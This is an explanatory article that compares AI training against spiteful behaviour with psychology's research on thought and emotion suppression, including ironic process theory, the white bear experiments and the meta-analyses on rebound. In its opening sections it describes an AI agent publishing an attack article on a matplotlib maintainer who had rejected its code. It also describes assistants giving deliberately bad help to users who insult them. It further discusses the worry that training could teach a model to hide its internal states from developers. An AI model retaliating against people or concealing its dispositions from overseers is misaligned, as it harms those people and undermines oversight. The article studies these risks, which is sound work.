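# Thought suppression, emotion suppression and AI training: which psychological findings carry over

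## Why compare AI training with suppressing a thought or a feeling?

Thought suppression means deliberately trying to keep a thought out of mind. Expressive suppression means trying to hide the outward signs of an emotion while feeling it. Psychologists have studied both for decades, largely to find out whether the unwanted thought or feeling goes away or stays and causes trouble. More recently, AI researchers have borrowed these ideas to think about language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models not to write certain things, which raises a similar question about whether the training removes a tendency or only its visible signs.

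Suppose a developer finds that a chat assistant sometimes answers hostile users with spite, by insulting them back, giving deliberately bad help, or threatening to make trouble later. The developer collects such exchanges and penalises the spiteful replies during training until they no longer appear in tests. What has happened to whatever produced those replies?

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, proposes a similar procedure, in which developers deliberately search for inputs that provoke conflict and then penalise spiteful behaviour. The paper defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want. A vengeful agent intrinsically values harming those it perceives to have wronged it. An agent that punishes a cheat only to deter future cheating is not vengeful in this sense, but it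 may behave in exactly the same way. The procedure therefore penalises behaviour even though spite is defined by motive. Macé and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because developers sometimes want AI agents to punish uncooperative behaviour and need tests that distinguish such punishment from spite.

Behaviour that looks like spite has already appeared outside the laboratory. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a case from February 2026. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and had rejected code that an AI agent submitted. The agent then published an article attacking him. Before the agent's operator came forward, Shambaugh weighed two explanations, either of which could have produced the same article. A person might have ordered the attack, or written into the file that sets the agent's personality that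 it should retaliate when crossed. Or the behaviour might have developed without any such instruction from milder lines in that file, such as "have opinions", which the agent could also rewrite.

Three worries about the developer's success come from psychology, and people easily run them together.

One possibility is that the disposition persists unseen. A person who keeps a straight face when insulted may still be just as angry. An assistant that has stopped writing spiteful replies may still contain whatever produced them. This could affect behaviour the developer never thought to penalise, such as how carefully the assistant checks the work of a user who has just insulted it.

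Another is that the disposition comes back stronger. Psychologists speak of a rebound when people who have stopped suppressing a thought have it more often than a comparison group that never suppressed it. Suppose the assistant originally gave spiteful replies to 50 of every 1,000 insulting messages, the penalty cut this to zero, and further training on legal documents later raised it to 40. That would be a bad outcome, but it would be a rebound only if the assistant gave more spiteful replies than an otherwise identical one that had the same legal training and no penalty. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses the weaker effect, which AI researchers call "alignment elasticity", the tendency of models to resist further training and slide back towards behaviour they picked up early on.

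The remaining worry is that the model learns to conceal the disposition, which is a stronger claim than that the disposition persists. A disposition can persist unseen because nothing triggers it. Concealment means that training has built or strengthened something that keeps the model's replies from reflecting what is going on inside it. The developer would then have damaged the evidence that would reveal the problem, and the concealment might spread to matters unrelated to spite.

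Another possibility is that the training worked as the developer hoped, and insults no longer trigger anything like spite. When the model first passes the tests, all of these possibilities look the same.

### How developers build and train an assistant

Telling them apart takes some idea of what is inside a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text. To write a reply, the program repeats the calculation and adds one fragment at a time. The network's weights are its stored parameters, the numbers that fix how the calculation goes. Training changes them, and ordinary conversation does not. Its activations are the temporary values it computes on a given input, and they are different for every input. In symbols, the network computes activations *h* from an input *x* and weights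 *θ*, and then an output *y*:

*h* = *f*(*x*; *θ*),  *y* = *g*(*h*; *θ*)

A representation is a pattern in *h* that carries information about a concept. Researchers read it out with a probe, usually a simple formula fitted to the activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) read out representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, and recorded its activations on those stories. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. The resulting direction is an emotion vector. As they emphasize, finding one for "angry" does not imply that the model feels angry, or feels anything.

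Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the network on a very large body of text, much of it written by people, adjusting its weights in small steps so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled character.

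This stage largely explains why an assistant would produce spite. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that frustrated customers phrase messages differently from satisfied ones, so a network that represents frustration will predict their messages better. Representing vengefulness likewise helps a network predict feuds in novels and quarrels on internet forums, so it can learn vengefulness without anyone intending it. Macé and colleagues add other routes. For example, if developers train agents in contests where only the top scorer counts, harming a rival helps an agent as much as improving its own score, and training may favour agents that do harm for its own sake.

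In post-training, developers shape the base model into a particular character, the assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it absorbed in pretraining. Developers apply the penalty on spite at this stage, commonly in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model's weights so that its replies score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly on pairs of better and worse replies. For the spiteful assistant, a pair would be two replies to the same insult, a civil one that training makes more likely and a vindictive one that it makes less likely.

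Both methods are usually output-based, meaning that the score depends on *y* alone. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) claims that nobody checks a model's internal states in post-training because nobody has that kind of access. This is too strong a claim about researchers, since Sofroniew and colleagues measured how post-training changed the activity of their emotion vectors, but it is a fair description of the score. The developer's penalty depends only on whether the reply is spiteful, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model behaves as specified.

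### Three things AI researchers call suppression

The developer can stop spiteful replies in ways besides training, and people call all of them "suppression". *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts such methods by what they change, and its scheme fits the symbols above.

The developer could add an instruction, such as "never be rude or vindictive", to the text that accompanies every conversation. This changes *x* but not the weights, so deleting the instruction undoes the whole intervention. The personality file of the agent that attacked Shambaugh seems to have worked this way, as text that set up the character and that anyone with access could edit.

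Training changes the model's parameters, *θ*, so the model computes its responses differently in every later conversation, without an instruction that it could follow or ignore. Ostermann and colleagues describe such changes as hard to reverse and note that RLHF often alters a model's behaviour broadly when the aim was narrower. For example, penalising spite might also make an assistant less willing to disagree.

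The developer could also edit the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. One way is to record the activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as spiteful and kind ones, and take the difference as a vector *v*. During a reply, the program replaces the activations *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the edit. The weights do not change, and the developer can switch the edit off at any time.

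Of the three, the written instruction looks most like what a psychologist does to a volunteer, because in both cases the request to avoid something also mentions it. Training involves no such request, so a finding about instructions is weak evidence about training until someone shows that the two work alike. Steering has no obvious human counterpart, except perhaps a drug or an electrode.

### Suppressing a thought and suppressing a display

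Suppression in people also takes several forms. Someone whose colleague has insulted them in a meeting might keep their face and voice neutral while fuming, which is expressive suppression. On the way home they might try not to think about the meeting, which is thought suppression. Lemaire, El-Hage and Frangou (2014), in *Reappraising suppression*, distinguish a third kind, experiential suppression, in which the person tries to dampen the feeling itself. Reappraisal differs from all three. The insulted person decides that the colleague was exhausted and meant nothing by it, and so comes to feel something else.

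Psychologists measure thought suppression and expressive suppression differently. For thought suppression, the main measure is how often the suppressed thought occurs during the attempt and after it. For expressive suppression, researchers compare what a person shows with what the person reports feeling and with bodily signs such as sweating and heart rate. *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material* raises the possibility that hiding an expression is not really emotion regulation, since it deals with displayed rather than experienced emotion.

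Even within human psychology, results for one kind of suppression do not automatically hold for another. Lemaire and colleagues observed that researchers had come to regard suppression in general as a bad strategy because of work on thoughts and expressions, and had assumed, largely without testing it, that suppressing feelings was bad too. Psychologists also disagree within each branch. According to *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, for example, they still dispute whether suppressing a thought works at all, let alone how.

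The worry that the assistant's spite will come back stronger comes from research on thought suppression. The worries that the spite persists unseen, or that the model hides it, come from research on expressive suppression.

### Who draws the comparison

AI researchers who start from thought suppression have mostly studied instructions in prompts. They rely on ironic process theory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's proposal that mentally checking for an unwanted thought helps keep it active. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tests whether telling models not to mention something makes them more likely to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses probes to compare a model's activations when a prompt mentions a concept, tells the model to avoid it, or leaves it out. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought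 Generation* (2026) also uses the theory as an explanation, in a case where models are told not to reveal an answer. It argues that a model probably has to keep representing the answer to avoid giving it away.

The worry about hidden feelings is about training, which is the spiteful assistant's situation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a public summary of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues, warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may teach it to mask what it represents inside. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) concerns distress rather than spite. Google's Gemma models can write despairing replies when users keep rejecting their answers, and the paper describes an attempt to train this out using DPO. It ends with a similar caution that in more capable models, removing the expressed emotion without addressing its causes might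 not be enough.

Anthropic also raises this concern in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its models to have. It wants to avoid Claude "masking or suppressing internal states it might have", including negative ones. The same passage asks Claude to use discretion and, in professional settings, to keep minor emotional reactions to itself unless asked, much as a person would at work. By that standard, a civil answer to an insult need not be masking, provided the assistant would describe its reaction honestly if asked.

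## What is ironic process theory, and what did the white bear experiments show?

The idea that a suppressed thought comes back stronger comes mainly from two experiments that Wegner and three colleagues published in 1987, in which they asked people not to think of a white bear. Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*, a page on Wegner's research, traces the bear to Dostoyevsky, who raised the problem in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863). The bear suited the experiments because it was harmless. Psychoanalysts had mostly written about people avoiding threatening thoughts, so difficulty in suppressing a harmless one would need another explanation.

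### The 1987 experiments

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice run, each student did this for two more five-minute periods, trying not to think of a white bear in one and trying to think of one in the other. In both, they rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or the bear came to mind. Half the students did the suppression period first. The researchers counted the bell rings and spoken mentions, treating a ring and a mention at the same moment as one thought.

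Students who began by suppressing recorded an average of 6.3 bear thoughts in that period and 22.1 in the next, when they tried to think about the bear. Those who began by trying to think about the bear recorded 16.4 thoughts, and then 7.3 while suppressing. Both groups averaged more than one bear thought a minute even while trying to avoid them. The rebound is the difference between 22.1 and 16.4, which means that students trying to think about the bear thought of it about a third more often if they had just spent five minutes avoiding it. These students also rang the bell faster as the second period went on, whereas in every other period the ringing slowed down.

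The experiment is limited evidence about everyday unwanted thoughts. The students showed the rebound after the experimenter asked them to think about the bear, so the rebound measures how much they dwelt on the bear when invited to. The bear might not have intruded while they thought about something else. The experiment also had no group that heard about the white bear and then talked freely. The students thought of the bear once a minute while trying to suppress it, which shows that suppression was incomplete, but without such a group we can't tell whether it backfired.

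The researchers suspected that the problem was how people distract themselves. Someone avoiding a white bear has nothing in particular to think about instead. They might think about the light switch, lose interest, remember what they are supposed to be doing, and so think of the bear again. By the end they have linked the light switch, the room and the experimenter to the bear, because they used each as a distraction from it. Once the ban ends, these things remind them of the bear.

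If this is right, a person who sticks to one distractor should end up with fewer reminders. The second experiment tested this by adding a group who were told to suppress thoughts of the bear and advised to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. During the thinking period, students who had suppressed without a distractor recorded 34.1 bear thoughts, against 21.0 for the Volkswagen group and 15.5 for students who had not yet suppressed anything. Thinking of the Volkswagen reduced the rebound but did not reliably reduce bear thoughts during suppression.

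Some details fit this explanation less well. Students who suppressed without a distractor also reported the most bear thoughts during suppression, 9.2 against 4.1 for those who suppressed second, so they may have been more inclined to ring the bell. The time students spent talking about the bear showed no such gap during suppression, and the rebound it showed afterwards (116 seconds against 65) was only marginally significant. If the explanation is right, students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often should also have thought less about the bear later. They did not, though the group was small.

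### Telling a rebound from a return

The invented counts below show how a rebound differs from the other possible outcomes of suppression. Each count is the number of target thoughts in a five-minute period, and the comparison group never suppresses.

| Outcome | Suppressing group, during suppression | Suppressing group, afterwards | Comparison group, in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suppression | 3 | 4 | 10 |
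| Immediate enhancement | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Mere return to the usual level | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Rebound | 3 | 16 | 10 |

The suppressing group's count rises steeply in both of the last two rows, but that alone doesn't show a rebound, which is the excess over the comparison group. In the first white bear experiment, the count rose by almost 16 when suppression ended, but most of that rise came from asking students to think about the bear. The rebound was only 5.7 thoughts.

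The comparison group's task also matters, because some experimenters let these people think freely and others ask them to concentrate on the target. Immediate enhancement is much more striking if people avoiding a thought have it more often than people trying to have it.

### The two processes

Wegner proposed ironic process theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) to explain why trying to control a thought sometimes works and sometimes has the opposite effect. According to the theory, when the insulted person tries not to think about the meeting on the way home, the attempt sets off two processes.

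The operating process looks for something else to think about, such as dinner or the song on the radio. It is conscious and takes effort, so interruptions easily disrupt it. The monitoring process looks for thoughts of the meeting, which are signs that the attempt is failing. It is unconscious and takes little effort. When it finds one of these thoughts, it restarts the operating process. In *Why the Mind Wanders*, Wegner compares the pair to a control system in which one part makes changes and another tests whether more are needed.

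Monitoring causes the trouble because the mind has to stay sensitive to thoughts of the meeting in order to detect them. This makes the thoughts more accessible, meaning that they come to mind more easily, much as a word does after someone has read it. When the person has attention to spare, this does little harm, because the operating process keeps awareness full of other things. Wegner did not think that suppression always fails, and in a later article, *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009), he credited the same monitoring with helping people avoid their worst mistakes in most situations.

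Now suppose the person also has to remember a nine-digit phone number. This cognitive load takes attention that the operating process needs, but the monitoring process needs very little and carries on. Thoughts of the meeting are now easier to have than if the person had never tried to avoid them, and there is less to keep them out. The theory therefore predicts immediate enhancement under load. Wegner expected suppression to backfire more than concentration does, because the monitoring process looks for one specific thing during suppression but for everything except the target during concentration.

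Ironic process theory needs a further assumption to predict a rebound. People can stop suppressing a thought at once, and *Why the Mind Wanders* describes monitoring as lasting only as long as the intention to control the thought. A rebound therefore requires the thought's extra accessibility to fade more slowly than the effort, so that for a while the thought comes easily and nothing opposes it. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), gives two routes to a rebound. Without mental load, people find plenty of distractors, which later remind them of the target thought. Under load, they keep failing to find distractors, and these failures leave the target more accessible. On this view, a rebound should follow suppression with or without load, while immediate enhancement should appear only under load.

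All of this assumes someone who intends to avoid the thought and who can run short of attention.

### Testing the theory under load

Wegner and Ralph Erber had already run the main test in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992). In their first experiment, participants tried either to avoid thinking about a word such as "house" or to concentrate on it, while responding to prompts with whatever word came to mind. The researchers made some of them answer quickly to add mental load. Under time pressure, people avoiding "house" gave it as their answer to "home" more often than people concentrating on it, and more often than people avoiding it without time pressure.

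The second experiment used colour naming. People name the colour of a word on a screen more slowly if its meaning is on their mind, because the meaning distracts them. Participants who were avoiding a word under heavy load named its colour more slowly than the colour of other words. Those avoiding it under light load showed no such delay, and neither did those concentrating on it.

Both experiments found what the theory predicts for suppression, but they measured accessibility. A blurted word or a slow response shows that "house" was easily activated, but participants may not have been consciously thinking about houses more often. The theory also predicts that people who concentrate on a word under mental load become more sensitive to irrelevant words, but the colour-naming experiment did not find this. Wegner acknowledged the failure, though a similar experiment he published with Erber and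 Zanakos in 1993 did find the effect.

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, also object that participants under load have to keep switching between tasks, which may interrupt suppression or strengthen memory for whatever is irrelevant to the current task. If so, a load that required no switching might not make suppression backfire. They criticise the original white bear experiment too. Telling students to ring the bell "every time" the bear came to mind suggested that it would, and the experimenters did not check how students tried to avoid the thought.

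The experiment closest to the case of the spiteful assistant tested sexist remarks. Wegner describes it in *Why the Mind Wanders*. He and two colleagues asked people to complete sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are...". They told some participants to try not to be sexist and gave others no special instruction. The instruction reduced the number of sexist completions when participants had up to ten seconds to answer, but increased it when they had to answer at once. The result was the same for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes. Because the comparison group had no special instruction, the experiment shows more directly than the word tasks that telling people to avoid something can produce more of it than saying nothing. This applies more to giving the assistant a written instruction not to be spiteful than to training it.

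Mental load can also disrupt attempts to control a feeling. In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people recalled a happy or sad event while trying to improve or worsen their mood. Those with no other task succeeded. Those rehearsing a nine-digit number reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction. Participants were trying to change what they felt rather than hide it.

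### Rival explanations

The effects could be real even if Wegner's account of them is wrong. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations, and they make different predictions.

The 1987 paper proposed that distractors become reminders of the suppressed thought. If so, the rebound should shrink when people stick to one distractor, as the Volkswagen experiment found. It should also shrink if they move to a different room after suppressing, because they leave the reminders behind. But this explanation does not easily explain failures at the very start of suppression. Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, make a similar point about any account that relies on earlier failures.

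Repeated priming is one such account. Each time the bear comes to mind, it becomes more likely to come to mind again, much as recently seeing a word makes it easier to recall. On this account, people who lapse more during suppression should show a larger rebound, and so should people who have encountered the thought equally often without trying to suppress it, because the rebound depends on exposure to the thought.

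Another account, from the psychologists Liberman and Förster, is that people notice how hard it is to keep the bear out of mind, infer that they must want or need to think about it, and later do so. Both this account and priming predict a larger rebound in people who failed more often, but only this one predicts that the rebound will shrink if people can blame their difficulty on something else, such as a noisy room.

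The 1987 data only weakly test the prediction that the two accounts share. Among the students who suppressed first, the correlation between bear thoughts during suppression and bear thoughts afterwards was −0.10, or roughly zero. Wegner and colleagues used this to reject an idea related to the inference account, that people work out their attitudes by watching what they do. However, with 17 students, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.4. That range includes moderate positive correlations, so the data rule out neither account.

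The last explanation is reactance, the urge to defy a restriction to win back one's freedom. Wegner and colleagues considered and rejected it in 1987, arguing that students who had to think about the bear had also lost some freedom and so should have rebelled just as much. Wallaert and colleagues questioned this assumption with a pilot study on sweets. Students told not to eat some sweets felt more restricted than students given no instruction, but students told to eat them did not.

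In the main experiment, 108 students wrote down their thoughts for five minutes while remembering either a one-digit or a nine-digit number, and ticked a column whenever they thought of a white bear. Half received the standard request not to think of one, and the other half received the same request with "but of course if you need to, feel free" added. With the standard request, remembering the longer number raised the average number of bear thoughts from 3.2 to 6.0. With the added permission, the average rose only from 2.8 to 3.2, which was not significant. The difference between the two increases was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

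Wallaert and colleagues took this as evidence for reactance, and separate groups of students did rate the softer wording as less of a threat to their freedom. The wording made no significant difference to how strongly students thought the experimenter expected them to want to think of the bear. But the result fits Wegner's theory better than Wallaert and colleagues allow. In the larger of two follow-up studies, with 339 students, those who had permission to fail reported trying less hard (4.5 against 5.2 on a nine-point scale). Wallaert and colleagues suggest that they needed less effort because the task was easier. But students who try less hard to avoid a thought could equally be monitoring for it less, in which case Wegner's theory would also predict fewer lapses under load. Separating the two explanations would require lowering the pressure without lowering the effort.

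## Does the rebound effect replicate?

Three meta-analyses of the white bear experiments and their successors each found a small rebound on average. In the latest, the rebound disappeared after a correction for the possibility that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

A meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound. Its size depended on which thought people were suppressing and on how experimenters measured it. People with clinical diagnoses did not rebound more than others, though few studies had included them. *Psychopathology and thought suppression* (Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012) compared clinical groups and found mostly small differences. For example, people with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) had the thought somewhat less often while suppressing it than people without such symptoms. In both papers,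 people had the thought less often during suppression than the comparison group did, so there was no immediate enhancement overall.

Wang and colleagues argued that the earlier analyses had not tested immediate enhancement fairly. Ironic process theory predicts it only when something else is taking up a person's attention, a case the 2001 analysis had not tested and the 2012 analysis had not reported separately. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted studies by whether participants carried a cognitive load while suppressing. They included 31 studies, published between 1987 and 2015, with 83 results, 42 from the suppression period and 41 from the period afterwards. They looked for studies in the reference lists of both earlier analyses, so the three analyses draw on overlapping evidence and are not independent confirmations.

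### The size of the effects

Experiments count thoughts in different ways, so a meta-analysis first puts their results on a common scale. Wang and colleagues used Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary:

*d* = (*M*<sub>suppressing</sub> − *M*<sub>comparison</sub>) / *SD*

A positive *d* means that the suppressing group had the thought more often. If the standard deviation is 10 thoughts, a *d* of 0.19 means that suppressors had the thought about two more times on average. With this effect size, a randomly chosen suppressor would have a higher count than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

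| When measured | Results | People | *d* | 95% interval | *d* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 | −0.53 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 | 0.52 |
| After suppression, no load | 38 | 1,555 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 | −0.08 |
| After suppression, load during it | 3 | 81 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 | 1.92 |
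| After suppression, all results | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 | −0.07 |

Without load, suppression worked, and the effect (−1.38) was very large. Someone trying to think of the target would have a higher count than someone trying to suppress it about 84 times in 100. Under load the effect reversed, as Wegner had predicted, but it was much smaller.

That flip is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Most studies that imposed a load imposed it on every participant, so the comparison is mainly between different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways. The loads also varied, and included memorising digits, answering quickly and enduring pain.

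Wang and colleagues also concluded that load does not affect the rebound, which is what the theory predicts. But they had only three results on this, from 81 people in total, and the interval runs from a large reversed effect to a large rebound. They call the estimate unreliable.

### What the correction does

The 41 rebound results come from 1,636 people, or about 40 per result. An experiment that compares two separate groups of 20 needs an observed *d* of about 0.64 to reach statistical significance. If the true rebound is 0.19, only about one such experiment in eleven will reach significance, and each of those will overstate the effect at least threefold. Detecting an effect of 0.19 reliably would take more than 400 people in each group.

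Publication bias occurs when journals prefer significant results or researchers do not write up the others. The small studies that get published are then mostly those that found large effects by chance, so the average published effect is too high.

It leaves a trace. Large studies get published whatever they find, because they are expensive and informative, while small ones get published when they find something big. In the published record, small studies therefore report larger effects than large studies. The correction estimates this trend and removes it. In its simplest form, it fits a line through the results:

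*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> · *SE*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *SE*<sub>*i*</sub> is the standard error of study *i*, which is large for small studies. The corrected estimate is *b*<sub>0</sub>, the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. A second version uses the squared standard error, which turns the line into a curve.

Wang and colleagues ran both versions on the rebound results. The straight line gave −0.18, and the curved version, which they preferred on technical grounds, gave −0.07. The second figure is not significantly different from zero, and neither indicates a rebound. The benefit during suppression also shrank, from −1.10 to −0.39 across all 42 results, but remained significant.

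They gave several reasons not to conclude that the rebound is unreal. The correction predicts the effect of bias but cannot confirm that unpublished studies exist. It also assumes that every study estimates the same underlying effect, and it becomes imprecise when studies vary widely, as these did. They estimated that 72% of the variation between rebound results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The table supports their criticism, because the same method applied to the three results under load gives an implausibly large corrected rebound of 1.92 standard deviations.

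The reply is fair, but it shows only that a rebound remains possible. It does not make the estimate of 0.19 trustworthy, because that figure comes from the same mixed set of studies, without correction. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the average using a method that gives large studies far more weight, the rebound without load fell from 0.19 to 0.03. They asked for large preregistered replications in several laboratories, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data.

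Counting individual results leads to a similar conclusion. Aneta Niczyporuk's review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) notes that the rebound was numerically reversed, meaning that people who had suppressed the thought had it less afterwards, in 18% of the cases in Abramowitz's analysis and 46% of those in Wang's. If suppression had no lasting effect, chance would produce a reversal in about half of all cases, which is close to Wang's 46%. The 18% fits a real effect better, but it could also arise if more failed studies are missing from the older literature. Niczyporuk concludes that researchers have not convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects.

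### Compared with whom?

Wang and colleagues included only studies whose comparison group tried to think about the target, and left out those that let it think freely.

The reason for comparing suppression with concentration, rather than with free thinking, is that Wegner's theory is about failures of mental control. Suppressing and concentrating are both attempts to control the mind, so load can make both fail, whereas someone thinking freely has no goal to fail at. Under load, people who are suppressing a thought should have it more often and people who are concentrating on it should have it less often, and the predicted effect is the difference between the two groups.

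For most practical questions, though, people trying to think of a white bear are the wrong comparison group. The −1.38 means that people avoiding the bear think of it less than people trying to think of it, which would be true even if suppression did very little. The +0.34 could arise partly because people trying to think of the bear under load had trouble keeping it in mind. It does not show that suppressors under load thought of the bear more than they would have if nobody had asked them to avoid it. The developer of the spiteful assistant would have the same problem if they compared it with a model trained to be spiteful.

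The design of an experiment can also distort the rebound. Some of the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled put a single group through a baseline period, then suppression, then free expression, and measured the rebound as the difference between the last period and the baseline. These studies had no comparison group that didn't suppress, so a thought that became more frequent simply because people had spent fifteen minutes with it would count as a rebound. In other studies, including the 1987 experiment, half the participants thought about the target in their first period and half in their second, after suppressing it. Fatigue could affect the two groups differently, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about rebound estimates from this second design.

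Most of these experiments also last only a few minutes. Experimenters have usually measured the rebound for about as long as people had been suppressing. Wang and colleagues could not say whether it lasts beyond the first ten minutes, and they found no tests of load in longer sessions. Wegner had speculated that the effortful search for distractions might become automatic with practice. If so, a person who has avoided a thought for months should be less vulnerable to load than a student who started five minutes ago, but the laboratory studies are too short to test this.

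### Counting thoughts

Experimenters cannot observe thoughts of a white bear directly, so they rely on participants to ring a bell or make a mark when they have one. But it is unclear which thoughts should count. Niczyporuk asks whether a participant should ring for a fleeting memory of the instruction, which itself mentions the bear, or only for a more detailed thought about the animal. Two people with identical streams of thought could therefore produce very different counts.

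People may also misreport their thoughts. Someone told to avoid a thought has a reason to leave out a few lapses, which would make suppression look more successful than it was. Someone who resents the instruction might report too many. The pressure to under-report goes away when suppression ends, so a group that had been hiding lapses might seem to rebound merely because it had started reporting honestly.

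Indirect measures, such as colour naming, avoid some of these problems. Wang and colleagues noticed that most studies that found immediate enhancement under load used indirect measures, while the only study under load that did not find it used self-reports. They inferred that self-reports miss automatic intrusions. Purdon's (2020) encyclopedia article *Thought Suppression* similarly suggests that measures of the after-effects of failed suppression, such as easier recall or attention drawn to related things, may be more valid.

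But the indirect measures may be tracking something other than how often people have a thought. Niczyporuk points out that many researchers who use these measures never check them against people's own reports, and that those who do don't consistently find agreement. The +0.34 may therefore mostly show that suppression under load leaves a thought easier to trigger, and be weaker evidence of how often people have it.

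### The think/no-think task

Another line of research has come close to the opposite conclusion. Its main method is the think/no-think task, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001. Participants learn pairs of words, such as BEACH and AFRICA, until seeing the first word reliably brings the second to mind. The experimenter then shows them some of the first words again, many times. For some of these cues they recall the partner, and for others they try to keep it from coming to mind. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review of memory control and emotion, explains that they have to look at the cue the whole time and that simply not saying the partner is not enough. Finally, in a surprise test, they try to recall every partner, including those of baseline pairs, which they learned at the start but have not seen since.

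People tend to remember the suppressed words less well than the baseline words, an effect called suppression-induced forgetting. This is a better comparison than most white bear experiments offer, because the same people learned both sets of words at the same time and then left the baseline set alone. Forgetting increases with the number of attempts at suppression, and paying people for each word they recall does not remove it.

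A second version of the test uses a new cue. Suppose someone learned ORDEAL and ROACH together, then practised not thinking of ROACH when they saw ORDEAL. If this only weakened the link between the two words, a cue such as "insect, r…" should still bring ROACH back easily. People often do worse on this version too, which suggests that suppression weakens the memory itself, although the effect is less robust than in the first version. Brain imaging fits this account, since during suppression activity rises in regions at the front of the brain and falls in the hippocampus, which retrieves memories. But *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* warns against assuming that this one pathway causes all such forgetting.

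Two meta-analyses found small to moderate forgetting in healthy people who tried not to retrieve a memory, with weaker signs of publication bias than in the white bear literature. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 96 results from 25 studies, and *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues) pooled 500 results from 120 studies. Stramaccia and colleagues found no significant forgetting in people with psychological disorders or high scores on related traits when they analysed them as one group.

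Individual replication attempts have been less encouraging. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006), in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, tried to reproduce Anderson and Green's result in three experiments and failed. Because the literature contained so few null results, Wessel, Albers and colleagues (2020) published early replication attempts that had gone unpublished. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, preregistered a replication with 150 people, run online with an experimenter present. They found an effect of *d* = 0.03 with the original cues, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.20, and *d* = 0.06 with fresh cues. The result with the original cues was nearly eight times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They noted that the online format might explain the result. Wolsink, Jacob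 and Merz (2026) found that suppressing a word does not slow its later recall, although one might expect a weakened memory to take longer to recall.

Niczyporuk concludes that the forgetting effect replicates reliably and the rebound does not. The claim about forgetting is too confident, because the preregistered study found no forgetting effect, and publication bias cannot distort a study of that kind. A registered replication of the think/no-think effect, run to a common plan in several laboratories, will be a better test. Niczyporuk described it as still in progress in December 2025. The programme of the Association for Psychological Science's May 2026 convention in Barcelona lists a talk on it by Kevin van Schie, without giving results.

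Failed replications of the think/no-think effect weaken the claim that suppression helps people forget, but they are not evidence for a rebound, in which suppression strengthens the thought. When the effect fails to appear, people remember the suppressed words about as well as the baseline words, not better.

### Training people to suppress their fears

The word pairs in the think/no-think task are very different from the thoughts that people want to be rid of. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) adapted the task, which Anderson helped devise, to real fears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed future events that they feared, hoped for or found neutral. For each event, they chose a cue word that would remind them of it and one word for a central detail.

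Mamat and Anderson randomly assigned 61 participants to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events. Over three days of video sessions, each cue for a suppressed event appeared 36 times, for four seconds each time. Participants had to recognise the event and then stop any thought or image of it. They left a matched set of their own events alone as a baseline.

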